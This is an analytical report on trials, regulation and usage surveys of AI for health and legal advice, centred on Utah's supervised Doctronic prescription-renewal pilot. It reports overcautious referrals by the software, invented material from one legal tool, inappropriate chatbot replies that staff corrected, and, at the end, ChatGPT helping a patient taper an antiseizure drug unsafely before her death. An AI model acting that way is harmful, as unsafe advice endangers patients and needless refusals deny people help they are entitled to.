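Supervision mattered in this trial. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. That is one correction for every eight people with access and, if Therabot replied to each of the roughly 26,000 messages users sent, about one for every 2,000 replies. Heinz thinks no generative AI is ready to work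 fully on its own in mental health.

A 2026 trial used a tougher comparison, face-to-face group therapy. After 12 weeks, university students in distress who used an AI platform had lower anxiety than those in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But the investigators thought AI was best suited to supplementing other care or helping early on, as Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* reports. Results also vary between products and patients. One chatbot did not help with anxiety or depression around the time of childbirth, according to Shroff's *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (2026). A regulator that approved "AI therapy" as a single function would overlook these differences.

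### Legal trials measure documents

The evidence on legal work is much thinner. The best-known trials give law students or lawyers an exercise and grade the result. In an early one, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) had 60 law students do four tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Stronger tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), in which 127 law students did six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter. They used OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal product called Vincent AI that looks up sources, or no AI. Both tools improved quality and, on most tasks, raised productivity by between 34% and 140%. However, o1-preview introduced some invented material into the students' work, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much as work done without AI. Looking up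 sources therefore seems to be a useful safeguard, though the students could also check the output in ways that most tenants can't.

Chien and Kim (2024) studied legal aid workers, who serve people who can't afford a lawyer. They gave 91 workers AI tools for up to two months, and about 90% said they became more productive. That figure depends on the workers' own impressions, because the study randomized extra help with using the tools but not the tools themselves. In experiments, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) showed legal advice to 288 members of the public. When people didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on advice from an AI than from a lawyer, which is a safety concern if the advice is wrong.

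None of these four studies followed a client to the end of a case, while the Kenyan trial followed thousands of patients. A legal trial could be easier to run, because courts record the outcomes. Researchers could offer an assistant to a random half of tenants with eviction notices and count how many in each group requested a hearing. If 30% would request one without help and the assistant raised this to 40%, about 350 tenants per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. South Carolina's volunteer programme is already collecting this kind of data.

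### Whether a professional should approve every answer

Many existing and proposed rules for AI require a professional to approve its output. In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla challenged this requirement in JAMA. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that once AI is better than doctors at a task, doctors who check its work will tend to make the results worse. It names five such tasks, including diagnosis and choice of treatment, and predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in some settings by 2030.

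Emanuel also co-wrote the April proposal for licensing clinical AI with Wachter, who holds the opposite view. Wachter expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

The argument depends on how often a reviewer misses an AI system's errors and how often the reviewer wrongly changes its correct answers. Suppose a doctor catches half of the errors but also wrongly changes 2% of the correct answers.

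| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 answers without review | Errors per 1,000 answers with review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 68 |
| 4% | 40 | 39 |
| 1% | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 |

Review reduces errors while the system is mediocre but increases them once its error rate falls much below 4%. At an error rate of 1%, the doctor prevents five errors and adds about 20. Review is still worthwhile at that rate if the average error it prevents is more than four times as harmful as the average error it adds. This could easily be true if doctors catch fatal doses and the errors they add are mostly unnecessary blood tests.

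Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them medical. The article reports that adding AI improved results where humans were better than the AI, but adding a human made results worse where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute this partly to experts' distrust of algorithms and partly to deskilling, the loss of skills that doctors no longer practise.

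In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it. That trial is now mainly of historical interest. In a 2025 follow-up, Goh's team tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. So adding a doctor doesn't always worsen an AI system's results, even when the system is old.

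The authors have commercial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Companies like these would gain if the law stopped requiring a doctor's approval. This is a reason to check the evidence carefully. Much of it comes from written cases and simulations, and in one comparison they cite, doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

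The article acknowledges that it relies on simulated cases. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Eric Topol, a cardiologist, objected that its claim "remains unproven" for this reason. Emanuel replied that the lack of rules on approval, liability and payment holds up trials with real patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, urges caution because of medicine's long experience with efforts to improve quality. In the Kenyan trial, for example, diagnoses and treatment plans improved without a measurable benefit to patients.

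But the Kenyan trial also provides some of the best real-world support for Emanuel's side. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of doctors review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. The panel judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was unjustified 72% of the time.

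These clinicians mostly failed to use good advice, which is the first half of the problem Emanuel describes. But their situation differed from signing off an AI's work. A red alert flagged a problem with a plan the clinician had already made and perhaps explained to the patient, so following the alert meant backing down. The clinical officers also had less training than doctors.

In other experiments, professionals made the opposite mistake and trusted the AI when it was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82% to 45%. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, written cases to diagnose.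 Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no such errors.

A reviewer who trusts the system too much catches few of its errors but also changes few of its correct answers to wrong ones, so requiring review would mostly add cost and delay. Utah's prescribing pilots report high agreement between doctors and an AI, but agreement alone can't show whether the AI is right or the doctors are deferring to it. A regulator could find out by adding known errors to the cases that doctors review and measuring how many they catch.

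The American Medical Association responded to the argument with a framework that keeps doctors at the centre of care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts that patients with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room, and says that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The framework gives doctors the job of weighing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. This is a reasonable case for having a doctor available, especially when a patient faces a difficult choice, but it doesn't show that a doctor's approval makes a routine diagnosis more accurate.

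### What the trials imply for tiers

The case for a tier with light supervision is strongest for taking a history before an appointment. Staff support made no measurable difference in China, and constant supervision in Boston led to only three brief remarks. A clinic saves little if one doctor has to watch every chat to shorten another's appointment. It could check a sample of chats and have someone on call for emergencies. But both trials depended on a professional seeing the patient soon afterwards, which a general assistant can't guarantee.

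Therapy needs closer supervision, at least for people with a diagnosed disorder. Therabot's staff had to respond to signs of danger. Having a therapist approve messages in advance would be too slow for someone in distress at 3 a.m., so it would probably be more useful to require regular checks of the conversations and a person who can step in quickly.

AI advice to clinicians seems safe enough for a low licensing tier, although even 9,691 patients were too few to rule out rare harms. Requiring clinicians to make the final decision does little for patients if the clinicians ignore good warnings. Penda found in its first study that coaching and feedback made clinicians more likely to act on red alerts, so a licence could require clinics to track how staff respond to alerts.

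Few trials have let AI make treatment decisions by itself. In a 2023 trial described in Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice assistant to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. The trial had only 32 patients, and the software followed rules set by clinicians. This supports a licensing tier for narrow tasks with fixed limits more than a general licence to prescribe.

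Evidence on broader decisions comes mostly from old records and simulations. UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* describes a study that compared an AI's first recommendations with doctors' final ones in 461 virtual urgent care visits. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the complaints were simple, the reviewers knew which advice came from the AI, and the system gave no advice in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. MIRA, a newer system that interviews patients, orders tests and proposes treatment, matched or beat doctors on hundreds of past emergency cases, but only in a simulated hospital record, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026).

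The Kenyan and Chinese trials and the Boston study all used models that are now well behind the best. Current systems would probably give bad advice less often, which strengthens the case for letting them do more. But better models wouldn't by themselves make clinicians heed a warning or patients describe their symptoms fully. Patients' incomplete descriptions were a large part of the problem in the Oxford experiment.

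None of these trials randomly assigned patients to either an AI whose every answer a doctor had to approve or the same AI without approval. Such a trial would test the disputed rule directly. If the AI made serious errors in 1% of cases and approval halved that rate, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group, roughly as many as in Kenya. For safety, it could begin with low-risk decisions, and a second doctor could check the unapproved answers before they reached patients.

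## Utah's supervised trials of AI prescribing

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which software from a company called Doctronic renews patients' prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first and will gradually check fewer if the results are good. The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox for AI, similar to the state's sandbox for legal services.

### How the software renews a prescription

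The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing also signed and promised that for 12 months it would not treat the software's prescription renewals as unlawful practice. Either the AI office or the company can end the agreement at any time.

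Suppose a man has run out of blood pressure pills. He opens a free account, proves his identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle. The software looks him up in a national pharmacy database, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it to his pharmacy.

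The software must pass the request to a doctor if the records conflict, the case looks complicated, or the drug may be harming the patient. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to one.

The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. It began with a list of about 190 common drugs that it could renew, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The list leaves out injections and controlled substances, such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

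Under the agreement, a Utah doctor would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. In the second phase, covering the next 1,000 patients, the software would start acting alone, and doctors would review every renewal afterwards. In the third phase, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples only 10% of cases, followed by a third with random sampling. With 1,000 patients, that could mean reviewing about 100 decisions in the second phase instead of 1,000.

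The state has since made the first phase harder to leave. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. Under the old rule, renewing enough blood pressure pills could have qualified the software to renew blood thinners. But the 250 prescriptions might come from far fewer patients, since, according to Doctronic, many return immediately to renew a second or third drug.

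### The first five months

Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026, while doctors were still approving every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors judged 31% of the software's referrals overly cautious.

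The table converts these percentages into results for 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctors' opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Send to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Send to a doctor | Doctor thought this was overly cautious | 87 |

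The actual number of requests was much smaller. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives a count. If the software recommended 150 renewals, for instance, doctors would have rejected four or five of them, and the true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 7%.

Agreement is also easy to achieve when most requests are routine. If doctors would have renewed the prescription in every case they called overly cautious, the first reviewers favoured renewal in 742 of 1,000 cases, and a system that approved every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Doctronic's software did better, agreeing with them in 848 cases, or 85%, but the comparison makes the 91% figure less impressive.

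The 97% figure is biased even further in the AI's favor, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also rechecked the 655 renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some of those too. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The published figures can't confirm this, because they don't show how often two doctors agree on an ordinary case.

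The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. They may have judged every case honestly, but their employer needs high agreement to reach the next phase, and reviewers who see mostly good recommendations may stop looking closely. The state has started an independent review, which will be more useful if the outside doctors judge each case before seeing the software's recommendation.

Even an independent doctor could miss some errors, because the reviews relied on information the software had gathered. If the man with the blood pressure pills forgets to mention a new kidney problem, and the pharmacy database doesn't show it, the software may approve the wrong drug and the doctor may agree. This is a realistic danger, since the Oxford experiment found that members of the public often left out important details when describing symptoms to a chatbot.

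About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where a doctor disagreed with the software, and put none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers got unsafe answers from the company's public chatbot, and the state replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

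The overly cautious referrals are a problem too, because those patients wait for a doctor they may not need. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But the AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If tuning led the software to approve all 87 of those cases, but also a tenth of the 193 that doctors thought it was right to refer, the number of renewals that doctors would question would rise from 22 to about 41 per 1,000. The software should therefore return to the first phase after any such change, because the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply to it.

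### The medical board's call to suspend the pilot

On 20 April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. All eleven were doctors or physician assistants. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check for side effects and new interactions. Without this, they warned, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started.

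The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals, but reminded it that its role was advisory. In a footnote, they added that the board should conduct this kind of business in public meetings.

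Alan Smith, the board's chair, summed up the state's attitude in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026): "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." According to the same report, none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

In April, the state had the better argument about safety, because suspending the pilot would have stopped a service in which doctors approved every prescription, arguably more scrutiny than many refills get. But the board was mainly worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each prescription, and on this the state promised little more than that the software would first have to be shown to be safe. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but doesn't set the scores it must reach.

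Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May. The consumer group feared that busy doctors would rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, and it asked for records of when doctors overrule the software. It also wanted the AI office to defer to the board on medical questions. Its support is a little surprising, because its own research found that medical boards often fail to act against dangerous doctors. But a board that is too lenient with colleagues may still know which drugs are risky to renew.

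In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, objected that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to act independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the software misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or works worse for disadvantaged patients, and it opposed any autonomous renewals until that evidence exists. Utah could collect much of this evidence while still in the first phase by paying outside doctors to take a full history from a sample of the same patients.

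| Objection | What it concerns | The state's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A refill needs a clinical reassessment | Safety | The software asks about symptoms and other drugs, and sends difficult cases to a doctor |
| Doctors may approve without really checking | Safety | An outside party will validate the company's data |
| Agreement doesn't prove safety | Safety | An independent review, and risk ratings of disagreements |
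| The board heard about the pilot too late | Who decides | A joint working group with the board |
| The AI office should defer to the board | Who decides | The board gives advice, and the office and the division decide |

Doctors have a financial interest in the dispute, since a patient who needs a refill may have to book an appointment. A better reason to value those appointments, given in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, March 2026), is that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. A patient who gets a refill without a visit may miss a blood test or a vaccination, and reviewers who check only the refill would not count that as an error.

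Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, also criticised the pilot for having no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's results. The pilot now has plans for both, and Mello has joined the group of doctors, lawyers and researchers that advises the AI office on pilots. The office makes every decision itself, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*.

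The federal government could also claim authority over Doctronic's software, though for now Utah alone decides whether it is good enough. The company considers the software part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but the FDA regulates software that treats patients if it counts as a medical device. Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

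### How prescriptions get renewed without AI

The medical board compared the software with a doctor who carefully reassesses each patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, used a lower baseline, the way American patients already get refills. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests and may not look closely at recent test results. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, usually without their earlier records. Utah also lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

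This is the right kind of comparison, because the pilot does harm only if patients end up worse off than they would have been without it. But the office admits it has no precise national data on how carefully clinicians review refills. It also concedes that a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the software has only a typed conversation and a list of past prescriptions. Missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, which Doctronic's drugs mostly treat.

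By allowing emergency refills, Utah already accepts some renewals made with little information. But these refills also give a patient who runs out of pills on a Saturday another source, which reduces the benefit of the AI.

The memo's main question was whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record, which might show a failing kidney or a drug that a hospital had stopped. The office considered three options:

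| Option | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | No renewal by the software unless it can get the record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment |
| B | Doctronic recommends sharing the record or having the appointment, and asks why if the patient declines |
| C | No new requirement |

It chose B, mostly to preserve access. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them would have no complete record to share. But under Option A they could have booked the free appointment instead, so it would have excluded only people who couldn't or wouldn't talk to a clinician, probably far fewer than 22.1% of adults.

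The office also argued that full records would add little safety, because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But in its own memo, the office cites metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as a medicine for which kidney tests matter, and it mentions liver tests for statins, which are also on the list. The case for Option B is therefore weaker than the office suggests, although recording why patients decline will at least show how much a stricter rule would burden them.

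Other parts of the memo tightened the rules. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about drugs of that kind. Flecainide has since come off the list, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Clinicians who reviewed the list before launch had removed several risky drugs but left flecainide on it. The boards might have caught this if they had been consulted earlier, so the argument about who gets consulted was partly about safety.

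The office proposed that before each refill of a blood thinner, the software ask the patient about unusual bleeding, symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, newly started painkillers that interact with the drug, and recent or planned operations. A single worrying answer would send the patient to a doctor. The patient would also need current laboratory results, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. The office wanted doctors to see patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, after 60 days and then every three months. These rules are stricter than the queue-based refills the office used as its baseline, and they preserve some of the contact with doctors that Mello worried about losing.

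### Who answers for a bad renewal

When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals, because the company was now helping to issue prescriptions. Under the office's current rules, companies in the sandbox cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money.

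Every renewal goes out under the name of a licensed doctor. The office presents this as proof that somebody is accountable, and it tells the public that the licensing standards for these doctors "are untouched". But in the original agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against doctors who only lend their names to the software's renewals and never deal with the patient. The state therefore might not discipline the doctor if a renewal injured a patient, though the patient could sue.

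The outcome of a lawsuit is also uncertain. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet worked out whether a company behind an AI prescriber bears the same responsibility as a doctor. Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins would get paid, but the patient would first have to prove that the renewal caused the injury.

### New prescriptions for acne, and other pilots

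Utah has approved several more pilots since Doctronic's. Legion Health and August AI also handle refills, each with its own list of approved drugs. Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the October approvals could eventually let AI provide drugs and care plans without human review. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state had also brought in outside evaluators by October. Bruce (2026) notes in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

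Nolla Health's pilot goes a step beyond refills, because its software diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. It uses photographs of the face and a fixed set of questions, and it can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the stages of review:

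| Stage | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Daily, after the software has issued the prescriptions |
| 3 | No number given | Weekly, on a sample |

One hundred patients is a small sample for a system that makes its own diagnoses. Even if doctors found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%. But a wrong acne cream usually does little lasting damage, and a patient can stop using it, so a short first stage is easier to defend here than for blood thinners. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but this figure has the same weaknesses as Doctronic's.

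The AI office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer could do more harm or harm that is harder to reverse. This protects patients in the pilots, but it means good results with acne or cholesterol pills will provide little evidence that AI could safely treat chest pain or adjust insulin. A regulator that approved those riskier uses because of the pilots would be making the same mistake as a state that judged nurse practitioners on simple cases and then let them treat complex ones.

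Utah already has about 40 more proposals to consider and is also thinking about permanent rules. One model in its slides for the medical board resembles proposals to license AI like a doctor. Under that model, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle discipline afterwards. The current pilots are a trial run for the residency stage.

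### What the pilots can and can't show

The pilots can show whether the software works, how often it refers patients to doctors and which drugs cause the most disagreement. They can also reveal common errors while a doctor is still there to correct them. Because of the pilots, the state has also had to publish contracts and argue about individual drugs, which it would not have done if the software had launched with only a disclaimer.

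The trials are much worse at detecting rare harm than common harm. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 prescriptions for one group of drugs, up to about 1.2% of such renewals could still be seriously wrong, by the rule of three. Later sampling may not catch these errors, because a random 10% sample misses about nine in ten dangerous renewals. The state could catch more of them by reviewing every renewal for blood thinners and only a few for allergy sprays.

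The state may never learn of some harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes that it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who bleeds after a prescription renewal will probably go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic. Matching the company's patients to hospital and insurance records would find many more cases than waiting for complaints.

The pilots also have no control group. If 2% of Doctronic's patients are hospitalized within three months, nobody will know whether the figure would have been 1% or 4% with ordinary refills. Simply comparing them with other patients in Utah wouldn't answer this, because people choose whether to use the service. Those who do may be younger, healthier and better at describing their symptoms, or they may have put off seeing a doctor for years. The memo acknowledges this problem.

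There is also no good evidence yet that the service helps anyone. The AI office has heard from people who like the all-night hours and the choice of languages, but it put off measuring most benefits until later phases. Doctronic and the memo both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines properly. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals won't help them. Other patients stop because of side effects or forget to take their medicines.

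A randomised trial could measure the benefit fairly easily. Utah could offer the service to a random half of patients whose prescriptions were about to expire, and use pharmacy records to see who went without medicine. If 20% of patients normally had a gap of more than a week and the offer cut this to 15%, about 900 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Some patients would ignore the offer, but this wouldn't matter because the comparison would include everyone who received it.

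As it moves to the second phase, Utah could also run the missing trial of the same AI with and without a doctor's approval. The state could end advance approval for a random half of the renewals, rather than for a whole group of drugs at once. It might need several years, or help from other states, to gather enough cases to detect serious errors, but with independent reviewers it would learn much sooner whether the changes doctors make are improvements.

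## Use of ungated assistants and the harms reported

In the first months of Utah's pilot, a doctor checked every refill that Doctronic's software recommended. Meanwhile, anyone in the state could ask a general assistant whether to stop taking the same drug, and no doctor would check the answer. Surveys show fairly well how many Americans do this and why. The evidence on harm is much weaker and comes mostly from lawsuits.

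### Who asks, and why

About a third of American adults have used AI chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey for the Pew Research Center in which 34% said they had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes, such as finding the cause of a symptom. In a poll that ended in early March, 32% told KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, that they had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year.

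A second poll by KFF (2026), in May, found that 29% of adults use AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

Most adults still turn to older sources for health information. In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had asked a health professional for information in the past year and 68% had used a search engine. But many search engines now put an AI summary above the results. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a late-2025 Gallup survey in which 61% of recent users had asked a general chatbot and 55% had used AI built into a web search. A rule that covered only chatbots would miss a lot of AI health information.

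Many of the questions are harmless. 59% of Raynes and Maese's recent users had asked about nutrition or exercise. But 58% had asked about physical symptoms and 46% about the side effects of medicines, and these questions often concern one person's case. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health have given it personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, and it is hard to see a reply to an uploaded blood test as general information.

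People who use chatbots for health tend to be better off than those who don't. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 48% of upper-income adults use them, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and the gap between college graduates and people who stopped at high school is about as wide. Most of the people affected by a ban could therefore probably get help elsewhere. When KFF asked users for their major reasons, the most common was wanting information quickly, cited by 65%. Fewer cited trouble getting care, but it mattered much more to young and poor users.

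| Major reason for using AI | All users | Under 30 | 50 and over | Income under $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not afford to see a provider | 19% | 29% | 12% | 32% |
| No regular provider, or no appointment available | 18% | 38% | 6% | About 25% |

Some people gave both reasons, so the share of users with at least one of them is between 19% and 37%. About 6% of all adults, or roughly 16 million people, cited cost. Among adults without insurance, 30% had used AI for mental health advice, about twice the share among insured adults, but insurance made no difference to the use of AI for physical health.

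Raynes and Maese got similar results with different questions. Among recent users, 14% said they could not pay for a visit and 16% said they could not get to see anyone. The share who could not pay was 32% in households with incomes below $24,000 and 2% in those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Another 21% of recent users turned to AI because a provider had ignored or dismissed them in the past. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) adds that 27% did not want to pay for a visit, which is different from being unable to pay.

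### What people would do without an assistant

The alternative to an assistant is often a long wait. AMN Healthcare, a staffing company, found in 2025 that new patients in large American cities waited an average of 31 days to see a doctor. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI benefits from presenting its product as filling a gap, but the figure is believable because most of the week falls outside clinic hours.

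Pollsters have paid less attention to legal questions, though the unmet need in law is probably greater. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for low-income Americans, reported in 2022 that they got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil problems that affected them substantially. They sought help with only about one problem in four, partly because many people don't realise that a problem with a landlord or a debt is a legal one. Without an assistant, most of these people would realistically search the web, ask a relative or get no help.

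None of these surveys measures the share of users who would see a professional if an assistant refused to answer. The closest question, in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, is whether AI advice had led people not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users said yes.

The projection that 14 million adults missed appointments looks too high. It would require about 100 million recent users, but the quarter of adults found to have used AI for health is only about 66 million people. Fourteen per cent of those is about 9 million, which is still a lot of missed appointments for one month.

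KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor. If the 14% who skipped a visit are among that 42%, about one in three of those who relied on AI alone would otherwise have seen a professional.

This is a crude estimate. KFF's question covered a year and Gallup's a month, and more people would have skipped at least one visit over a year. But someone who asked ten questions and skipped one visit counts as a yes, even though the other nine questions replaced no visit. People may also exaggerate how readily they would have gone to the doctor. A third is below the 44% that a ban needed in the earlier worked example, but the harms in that example were invented. In law, the share would surely be much lower.

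The survey question also leaves out visits that happen because of AI. About one in six adults told KFF they had used it to help decide whether to seek care, and some must have gone as a result. A ban would prevent those visits. Raynes and Maese found that 22% of recent users thought AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, but they don't report how many made an appointment they would otherwise have skipped. Developers could investigate this cheaply after an outage by asking a sample of users what they did instead.

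### What satisfied users can and can't tell us

Most people who use chatbots for health are satisfied with the information they get. In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 47% of these users called it extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% of little or no help. KFF found that 92% of those who asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied.

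Favorable reports from users are only weak evidence that an assistant is safe. A person whose rash clears up will probably credit the cream the assistant recommended, even if the rash would have gone away anyway.

The reports of bad advice have a similar weakness. Raynes and Maese found that 11% of recent users believed AI had recommended something unsafe. Some of these users may have been wrong, and others presumably ignored the advice because they could see it was unsafe. A survey also can't count the errors that users don't notice, which are the most dangerous.

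Users seem cautious. Only 4% of recent users in the Gallup survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and about a third distrusted it. Their caution should limit the harm, although some evidently still skipped appointments.

### The lawsuits over medical advice

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. It helped her reduce her daily 400 milligrams of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures, towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Doctors told the newspaper that reducing the dose this way was unsafe and could trigger seizures.

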